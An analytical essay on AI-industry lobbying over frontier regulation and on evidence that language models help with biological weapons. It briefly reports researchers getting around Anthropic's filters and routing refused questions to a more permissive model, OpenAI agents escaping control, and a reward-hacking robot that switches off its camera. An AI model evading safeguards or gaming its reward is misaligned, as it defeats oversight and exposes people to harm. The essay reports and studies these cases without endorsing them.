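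In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws and that regulation should not weaken existing liability. A company that followed the rules could therefore still be sued. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would probably ask for immunity in exchange for accepting regulation, and Amodei did not.

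His proposal would still be expensive to comply with. It goes well beyond SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish documents, and each of its five elements needs skilled people whom a new frontier developer would have to hire while paying for its first large training run. When Amodei proposed mandatory tests for biological weapons and three other risks in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations of locking in dominance. Whether this version would deserve them depends heavily on where Congress sets the thresholds and who pays for the tests. Public funding could remove much of the fixed cost that disadvantages small firms.

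## Security arguments used against regulation

A company can also profit by persuading officials that national security requires fewer rules. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about this. OpenAI made the national-security argument for fewer rules in writing in March 2025.

### OpenAI's offer to the White House

The White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, a set of policies meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. In reply, OpenAI (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Officials would learn about the risks and abilities of new models and could test them at secure federal sites. In exchange, participating companies would get protection from liability, classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts (including national-security work), and relief from state regulation.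 OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year.

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company asking for access, contracts and favorable rules all at once, but warnings about weapons played a small part in its requests. It mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear dangers as risks that classified intelligence could help companies manage. It opposed state laws mainly by pointing to China, arguing that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which might "undermine our national security."

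The government would have received little in return, because most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under President Biden (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI offered the same terms to "AI companies of all sizes", so the proposal is poor evidence of a plan to exclude startups. Governor Newsom had already vetoed California's SB 1047, the state measure that the proposal named as an example.

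Google also asked the administration to override what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI. In its submission, Anthropic (2025) supported American "dominance and leadership" in AI but did not ask for an override.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws, and Congress has not done so. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that November through the annual defense bill. Senator Brian Schatz promised that Democrats would block the bill if it contained the measure, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*. The measure stayed out of the bill. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but in December 2025 President Trump signed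 one that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Does winning the race require deregulation?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that such appeals to security are self-defeating. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that the national-security benefit of each month of extra speed outweighs any danger that oversight could prevent. He finds this belief in both Washington and Beijing. For example, China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 rules for generative AI. Each country then cites the other's speed as a reason to remove its own safeguards, which leaves both less safe.

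Abiri writes that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and a country that takes the lead without safeguards is safer than one that takes more care.

He has good evidence that leads are short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. These gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and far more private investment than China. Some of the narrowing isn't real, because scores on an old test bunch together as every model approaches full marks. But the more recent estimates by Epoch AI and CAISI also suggest that leads are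 short.

A short lead can still be useful, and Anthropic's seems to have helped defenders when it withheld Mythos Preview. This partly supports Abiri, since the lead was valuable because Anthropic used it to be cautious. But it also suggests that he dismisses the value of being ahead too quickly.

His evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. He cites a British program that lets financial firms test products under supervision, and says its successful participants attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But firms that complete such a program may have been better to begin with. He also reports that the typical American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That shows a well-funded regulator can work faster, but it doesn't show that companies would be slower without one. A survey he presents as early evidence about AI regulation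 asked investors about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

To show that Chinese developers are regulated too, Abiri notes that a mandatory security review held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. But this example also weakens his argument, because if leads last only a few months, such a delay could use up an entire lead. Abiri could answer that later Chinese models cleared review within weeks, and that a lead so easily lost was not worth much. He also concedes that bad rules can do real damage, and reports that 90% of small banks said their compliance costs had risen after the Dodd-Frank Act.

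Abiri tests the claim about security with a timetable borrowed from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. Its risks are cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term, and loss of control over very powerful systems in the longer term. Abiri argues that if governments stop screening orders for synthetic DNA and stop requiring tests of AI models, groups with modest resources could do what once took a state laboratory. He considers the warning about biological weapons, which critics call a pretext for regulation, one of the best reasons not to deregulate. His argument depends on the danger being real, and for that he relies mostly on other researchers.

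### Did the companies cause the deregulation?

Abiri shows that companies and officials used the same language, but not that the officials got it from the companies. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, seven weeks before the submissions. OpenAI's letter opens by quoting the executive order in which Trump promised to "sustain and enhance" American dominance, and Google welcomed the same goal. The companies were telling the new administration what it already believed, so their letters are weak evidence that they changed anyone's mind, though good evidence of what they wanted and which arguments they expected to work.

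Abiri also treats Anthropic's submission too much like OpenAI's. He presents Anthropic's request that the government "eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" as a plea for regulatory relief. A forum summary, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, lists the request under the government's own use of AI, next to problems with federal purchasing. Anthropic seems to have wanted federal offices to buy AI more easily, which would have helped its sales without weakening any safety rule for developers.

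Abiri's point about Amodei's Senate testimony is stronger. Amodei warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, but he also rejected a pause because it would hand power to adversaries. Abiri thinks this combination encourages acceleration rather than regulation. But Amodei also asked the senators for a system of testing and auditing, so he was using competition with adversaries to argue against a pause, not against regulation. Three years later he argued for a slower pace.

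### Safety tests in place of laws

Companies can also weaken regulation by offering a substitute for it. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's account of how software can reduce the burden of law. Some software avoids existing rules, as music-sharing programs tried to avoid copyright law. Yew and Judge add that technology can also change the rules governments write next, which Wu saw mainly as work for lobbyists. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a small controlled fire to remove the fuel for a larger one.

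They apply the idea to tests of dangerous capabilities. AI companies promise to add certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of danger, and they describe the tests as rigorous to make the promise credible. When lawmakers propose making the protections mandatory, the companies reply that the science of testing is too young. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Further research then makes the voluntary promises look more scientific, and legislation can be delayed again.

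The two claims can both be true. A test can be good enough to guide a company that is free to change it next month, but too crude to write into a statute. Still, the companies benefit from both claims, and Yew and Judge are right to notice that the science is called mature or immature depending on who is asking. Yew and Judge also compare outside evaluators to the credit-rating agencies, which depended on fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

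Their account of Anthropic and SB 1047 doesn't mention that Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had asked for a weaker bill, and California's legislators had removed or softened several provisions it disliked, including the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. But if Anthropic had cited the immaturity of the science only to prevent legislation, it would have had no reason to tell Newsom this.

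Later events support Yew and Judge's argument better than their own example does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have safety frameworks, but the companies still decide what the frameworks contain. The voluntary documents therefore didn't prevent a law, but they largely determined its content. An unfriendly reading is that the industry wrote its own regulations. It is also possible that legislators copied the only working model available, and that requiring companies to keep their promises is a sensible start.

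Yew and Judge make a similar argument about open models. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final act contains an exemption close to what Google requested, though many other groups wanted it too. Tran and colleagues call Yew and Judge's account compelling but caution, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, that a rule can match a group's wishes without that group having captured anyone.

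Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques are useless or that every company using them is being dishonest. A test for biological risk could catch a dangerous model and also help its developer argue against a law. Their theory would be hard to disprove if any safety measure counted as lobbying. It is more useful as a prediction that companies will support testing until it becomes compulsory.

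The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* gives the example of August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the government while much of the industry was opposing SB 1047. The prediction fits OpenAI's conduct that month but not Anthropic's.

### What each company lobbied for

The companies' records differ a good deal. In the table, the "code" is a voluntary guide, published in 2025, to complying with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A dash means the company took no prominent public position.

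| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal override of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the "high-risk" class; later signed the code | Opposed | Asked California to accept federal or European commitments instead | Supported the final version | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Signed the code | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Endorsed | Criticized an early version, supported the final one | Opposed the ten-year ban on state laws |
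| Google | Asked for an open-source exemption; later signed the code | Opposed | — | — | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Meta | Refused to sign the code | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it passed | Opposed it through the AI Alliance, an industry coalition | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | Elon Musk supported it | — | — | — |
| Nvidia | — | — | — | — | Jensen Huang supported it |

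OpenAI's public statements differed most from its lobbying. In May 2023, about a week after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. TIME then published documents showing that in 2022 OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials, arguing that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. Some of the changes OpenAI wanted appeared in the final law.

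OpenAI had an arguable case, since the draft law regulated uses and the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants. Altman had proposed a license for models above a certain level of capability, which did not commit him to supporting every rule for weaker ones. But in 2024, OpenAI also opposed a California bill that would have imposed duties on only the most powerful models. It told the bill's author that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of AI's importance to competitiveness and national security.

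Warning about weapons directly helps the case against regulation only when it is used to argue that AI should be left to the federal government rather than the states. The federal government has the classified intelligence and the weapons scientists, so it seems the natural regulator of a weapons risk. But when Congress has passed no law on the subject, keeping the states out means that nobody regulates it. OpenAI's argument for federal expertise was reasonable in itself, but it became self-serving in 2025, when the company asked for protection from state bills. Fortune (2025) contrasted that request with Altman's earlier calls for regulation. That May, Altman told the Senate he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

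In September 2026 OpenAI changed direction again and called for mandatory national safety rules. Trump was dismissing the need for new regulation that same month, so the call was not simply flattery of the administration. But OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and had just disclosed serious failures to control its own agents, so it had reasons to appear responsible. It has consistently preferred national rules to state ones since 2024. A good test of its new position would be whether it supports a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in place.

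Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction, yet Google opposed SB 1047 and asked for the override. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a federal "frontier AI regulatory organization" for the most capable models and no new regulatory regime for weaker ones. It separates the national-security dangers of frontier models from the social and consumer problems of ordinary chatbots. This focus on weapons can justify strict rules for a few models while leaving most of a company's products alone.

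Anthropic's lobbying matched its warnings more often, although it usually asked for lighter versions of the laws it later supported. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the RAISE Act's fines could threaten small companies. Musk's support for SB 1047 also matched his warnings. Meta and Nvidia were consistent too, since neither made weapons risks central to its message and both wanted few restrictions. In December 2025 Nvidia's Huang said that state-by-state regulation would create a national security concern.

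The companies that relied most on the argument about a race with China were therefore mostly those asking for less regulation. The company that warned most about weapons risks was the most willing to accept a binding law. OpenAI used both arguments, and its position on regulation moved back and forth.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The industry's campaign money went mostly to the side that wanted lighter rules. Leading the Future, a political fund started in August 2025, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million. Its main backers include a16z, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, who later complained about money from people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI. The fund wants a single national policy in place of state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

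In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded the group, which hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in all. Meta had its own political funds, and The New York Times reported that month that the company planned to spend $65 million on state elections. These figures predate the busiest months of the campaign, so they probably understate what both sides spent by November.

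On those early figures, Leading the Future had more than six times as much as Anthropic gave. That gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI industry as a whole was trying to buy regulation. It fits better with the narrower charge that Anthropic hoped to profit from strict rules, since a company with that motive would give money to candidates who support them. But a company that sincerely feared a pandemic would do the same, so the donation doesn't show which motive Anthropic had.

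Brockman's donations are personal, and OpenAI is not responsible for them. Still, by September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory rules while Brockman, its president, was among the largest donors to a fund that opposed the strictest state laws. A legislator would have had good reason to be confused about what OpenAI wanted.

### What Washington had enacted by December 2026

More than three years after Amodei's testimony, no federal statute required a frontier developer to test its models for biological risk, publish a safety plan or obtain a license. The reporting duties in Biden's order lasted only 15 months. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News in September 2026, still described the market as unregulated. At the time, OpenAI was arguing that developers needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate.

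The warnings may have influenced policies that are not laws. The Action Plan of July 2025 recommended stronger safety testing, and Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. It also said the plan lacked strict export controls and standards for transparency in AI development.

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that in 2026, less than a year later, the administration was turning to the same agency to review new models, and that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to search for flaws in Microsoft's products. The administration apparently changed its mind because a model could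 find such flaws, after years of warnings had failed to persuade it. Even then, the government relied on voluntary reviews, private pressure and, for 18 days, export rules that Congress had written for other purposes.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and other news outlets, it calls for internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as "morally binding."

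The accord gives its signatories some of what critics say these companies want. They can tell customers and investors that they meet a standard agreed with the president, and they have a reason to keep meeting White House officials. But it does not require a startup to do anything or stop Moonshot from publishing a model. Meta and Nvidia also signed, even though they had resisted much of the proposed regulation, which suggests that they expected the accord to constrain them little. The accord resembles the voluntary partnership that OpenAI proposed in 2025 more than the licensing agency that Altman requested in 2023. It fits Yew and Judge's theory better than the theory that companies wanted strict rules to keep out rivals.

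If Anthropic or OpenAI was trying to secure federal rules that would protect it from competitors, it achieved very little. Developers did not need a federal license or have to pass a mandatory federal test. The informal controls of June 2026 came closest to such rules, but they took Anthropic's and OpenAI's own products off the market or delayed them. This doesn't rule out that either company wanted protection, but critics who describe a federal barrier to competition are mostly describing a proposal.

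The absence of a law also doesn't prove that companies captured Congress by invoking China. Congress has failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and it might have failed to regulate AI even without lobbying. But the lack of binding federal rules is the outcome some companies wanted, although others had asked for such rules.

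## Whether the biological risk was real

Congress has never required developers to test their models for biological risk. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much the models can help somebody make a weapon, and so does part of the case against the companies. If good evidence supported the warning, we don't need a hidden motive to explain why a company gave it. A company can still exploit a true warning or sincerely give a false one, but the critics' explanation becomes more plausible if the companies kept warning for years with little evidence.

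### Amodei's forecast

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the steps require specialized knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. The researchers found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably." Amodei said there was "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would supply all the missing pieces if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large attack.

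Senators of both parties were alarmed, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), although Amodei had said that AI could not yet help build a bioweapon. He described his research "at a very coarse level of detail", offered private briefings, and said that the officials Anthropic had already briefed found the results "disquieting." A company should not publish a list of the steps its model can help with, but this secrecy meant senators had to take Anthropic's word for the results.

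The forecast was also less straightforward than Amodei made it sound. He based it on growth in the number of AI chips, their speed, and the efficiency of training methods. By his figures, these together multiplied the effective computing power behind the best models by roughly 6 to 20 each year. That growth is a good reason to expect much better models, but it is not evidence of how good a model has to be before it can guide an amateur through growing a virus, or of whether text on a screen can do that at all.

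People with no AI model to sell were saying similar things. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, had raised some of the same concerns in the Senate that March. In November Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asked senators for a rapid assessment of whether President Biden's AI order dealt adequately with the worst biological risks. He also wanted developers to test their high-risk models and a government agency to audit them.

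The two to three years in Amodei's prediction ended in July 2026, and by then no public report had linked a biological attack to an AI model. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because he predicted what models could do without safeguards, and the leading companies added safeguards. A better test is to remove the safeguards and see what people can do with the models.

### Plans on paper

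Researchers first studied attack planning, which they could do without a laboratory. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest in which twelve teams of three planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans, all of which had serious flaws. The teams used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the experiment may have understated what an unrestricted model could do.

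RAND had accepted grants from Open Philanthropy, which had ties to Anthropic's leaders, but still published a result that made the danger look less urgent.

OpenAI released its own study the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology, gave them all internet access, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. The biologists used a research version that was less likely to refuse. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the larger gain among biologists suggests that trained people may get more out of a model than beginners.

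Both studies fit Amodei's statement that AI could not yet help much. They tested 2023 models, so they provide little evidence about his forecast.

By 2025 the models were doing better, and much of the evidence came from the companies. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, Anthropic asked participants to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The company decided that it could no longer rule out the danger and released the model with stricter safeguards, a step it has called a "precautionary decision."

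That summer, OpenAI, Google and xAI also disclosed that their models often showed more biological expertise than human experts, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. xAI's disclosure is useful evidence because the company had emphasized the danger much less in public. Still, each company was reporting on its own product. In December 2025, Bloomfield and colleagues thought that frontier models probably still lacked the critical skills for making a weapon.

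Outside researchers have confirmed the improvement in knowledge. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done at a computer. The models did better still on their own, so the novices were not using their full capability.

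### Work in the laboratory

Answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with the practical work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

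The experiment centered on three tasks that resemble how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that does not cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Few succeeded at all three tasks, and the results surprised the people who had tried to predict them.

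| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no measurable difference. That overestimate is a reason for caution when relying on expert opinion about this risk.

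AI may still have helped the participants in the trial. Those with AI got further on average, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

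The details suggest why good answers did not lead to finished work. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because copying a technique is easier than following a description of one. Participants with AI also found it less helpful over the weeks, and those who used it most did no better at the cell task than those who used it less.

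Opus 4, the model that prompted Anthropic's stricter safeguards, was among those available in the laboratory. A model can therefore greatly improve a written plan without helping a beginner much with laboratory work, so an official who relied on Anthropic's figure alone would overestimate the danger from amateurs. A ten-person pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues in 2025, which used a different laboratory task, also found no significant effect.

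The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, partly funded the trial by Hong and colleagues. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. The trial did not produce the frightening number they may have hoped for.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not, such as obtaining equipment and materials and combining the separate tasks into one complete project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, previous training, or a better model. The trial ended about two years after Amodei's testimony, so its result is evidence against the early end of his forecast but doesn't test the later end.

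### Newer models and trained users

For the models of 2026, the evidence again comes mainly from their developers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released with the model's announcement, describes a trial in which PhD biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI did significantly better than those with only the internet, but no plan was fully workable. OpenAI's results that year were mixed. Its GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on a test about laboratory protocols, below the human expert average of 54%.

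Anthropic distinguishes between helping a beginner recreate a known weapon and helping a skilled scientist do something new. In September 2026 it said that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could not give the same assurance about its current ones. The company was admitting uncertainty and had not found that the models are dangerous. Its statement also shows that its concern in 2025 was mostly about beginners, the group for whom the laboratory evidence is weakest.

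Trained users deserve more attention. A biologist can recognize a wrong answer and may need help with only a few difficult steps, while a beginner needs help with nearly everything. Yet no large public trial has measured how much AI helps experienced people in a laboratory, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models.

Models may also become more useful when they can operate other software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining general-purpose AI with specialized biology programs could create abilities that testers would miss by examining each separately. That is plausible, but the brief comes from the developers' own association and describes what might happen.

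### The accounts that Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives evidence of what people had asked its models to do. It describes five cases of biological research in which scientists had got around the company's restrictions on where people may use Claude.

One scientist asked for help with a grant application for research that could make chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, which was for work at a military institute. Another scientist spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited this researcher to two of the weakest, which Anthropic believes helped mainly with clerical work. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox.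 The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins that might have medical uses.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats." When it examined a month of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* left out that qualification and presented all 35 as potentially concerning. Senators also dropped a qualification when they repeated Altman's hopes for curing cancer.

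Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defense at the Pentagon under President Obama, read Anthropic's account before publication. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that people were covertly using AI to try to make dangerous pathogens. Both know the subject well, and neither sells AI models. But Weber's description goes beyond what Anthropic claimed, and the published cases do not show that anyone was developing a weapon.

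The cases also do little to confirm Amodei's forecast that AI would give many more people the ability to attack, because they involved working scientists who already had training and laboratories. They are better evidence that such scientists want American models enough to use them in secret. The chikungunya group's software supplier arranged for a more permissive model to take the questions Claude refused, so research may continue even when one company's filter blocks a question.

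Anthropic had something to gain from the publicity. It was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and one of its researchers had resigned over safety two days earlier, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Its advice that developers offer advanced biological abilities only to trusted users also suits a company that sells closed models. But a company that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to say that most of the work was ordinary.

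### Outside judgments

The most thorough independent assessments come from a large international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who advises governments on AI safety. Bengio testified beside Amodei in 2023 and shares many of his fears, but he sells no AI products. In January 2025, the group's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found growing evidence that AI was lowering some of the barriers to biological weapons. The group considered the real-world effect unclear, partly because much of the important evidence is secret and the most realistic tests are often illegal. An update that October, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), described the evidence as "limited and contested."

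By February 2026, the experts were more confident in their assessment of models' knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI matches or exceeds experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but that "substantial uncertainty" remains about how much AI raises the overall risk. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* links this uncertainty to the practical difficulty of producing such weapons.

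In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs, argues that past programs depended on hands-on skill and good organization, which written instructions cannot replace. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had money and trained scientists, but nobody is known to have fallen ill when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. One reason was that the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. A capable AI model might have caught that mistake, but it could not have run the cult's laboratory.

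The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports this view, because assembling DNA and producing the virus proved harder than the researchers had expected. But over half of the beginners kept cells alive using only the internet, a task that was supposed to require an experienced teacher. Some laboratory skills may therefore be a weaker barrier than skeptics think, even without AI.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues concluded that research on AI and biological risk was immature and that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. Several of them worked for Cohere, which sells AI models, so some skeptics also had a commercial interest in the question.

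Leicht and Phillips-Robins, policy analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, are more worried. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), they point out that companies trained models to write software and got models that were also very good at hacking. The same companies now want models that do biological research, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect those models to be able to help with weapons too. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a model can carry out a whole cyberattack on a computer, but a person still has to grow a virus. Their better argument is that biological defenses take a long time to prepare, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

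### What an official could reasonably believe

In the summer of 2023, an official had Amodei's summary of unpublished research, similar concerns from Matheny, and no good public experiment. That was enough to justify testing models and paying for independent studies, which is roughly what Amodei and Inglesby asked for, but not banning open-weight models. The Commerce Department's later advice to collect evidence first was sensible. Amodei's warning was a reasonable guess from thin evidence. People outside the industry were making much the same guess, so there is no need to assume that he gave the warning for money.

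Officials now have better grounds for believing that AI can supply expert knowledge and improve a plan, especially for someone with training. There is still no public evidence that a chatbot can take a beginner all the way to a working pathogen, and the best trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 could not do so reliably. Saying that events have confirmed the 2023 warning therefore overstates the case, but the laboratory trial is a weak reason to dismiss the warning, because the models it tested are now more than a year old.

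Even a modest effect could matter, because a pandemic might kill millions of people. But if AI multiplies a tiny chance of success by 1.4, the chance is still tiny, and nobody knows how many people would try. The government could reduce some of this uncertainty fairly cheaply by repeating the trial with current models and including people who have laboratory experience.

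## What the companies did when caution was costly

It was reasonable for a company to warn about biological weapons in 2023, but a company could do so without much believing the warning. Sincere and cynical companies would give the Senate much the same testimony, so their conduct when caution costs money is better evidence of what they believe. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point about Anthropic's promise to put humanity's benefit first. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, she said the real test comes if keeping such a promise "becomes costly".

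### When an act counts as evidence

Economists call this kind of revealing act a costly signal. Michael Spence gave the standard example in 1973. An employer can't see how able a job applicant is, but can see whether the applicant has a degree. However much a degree costs, it is evidence of ability only if able people find it easier to earn and are therefore more likely to get one.

A company's action is evidence of sincerity only if a company that cared about profit alone would be less likely to take it than a sincere one. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a company is sincere. Suppose also that a sincere company has a 60% chance of taking some expensive action, and a purely self-interested one has a 30% chance. If the company takes that action, the chance that it is sincere rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. A speech would barely change our estimate, because nearly every company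 would give it, sincere or not.

| What we observe | Probability if sincere | Probability if self-interested | Chance of sincerity, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech about danger | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| One costly act | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |
| No such act, when there was an opportunity | 0.4 | 0.7 | 36% |
| Three independent costly acts | 0.216 | 0.027 | 89% |

These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic helps with real cases. A critic who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the company is sincere ends at 33% after one costly act, so people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the company. Several acts are much stronger evidence than one only if they have separate explanations. A wish to be known as the careful AI company would explain many of Anthropic's actions, so we should not count each of them as fully independent evidence.

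### Warnings before there was much to sell

In 2016 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed accidents, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its camera. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was closer to the later warnings. Its 26 authors included Amodei and Jack Clark, later an Anthropic co-founder, but most worked outside the AI companies. The paper warned about automated hacking, drone attacks and propaganda. It also suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it, and consider having a central provider license access.

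These papers took little sacrifice to write, so they are not costly signals, but their dates are useful evidence. Amodei worried publicly about the misuse of AI three years before he co-founded Anthropic, when there was no chatbot market to protect. He may have had other selfish reasons, since a new field brings its founders attention and grants. But a plan to keep out competitors is a poor explanation for his warning, because he gave it before there was a product.

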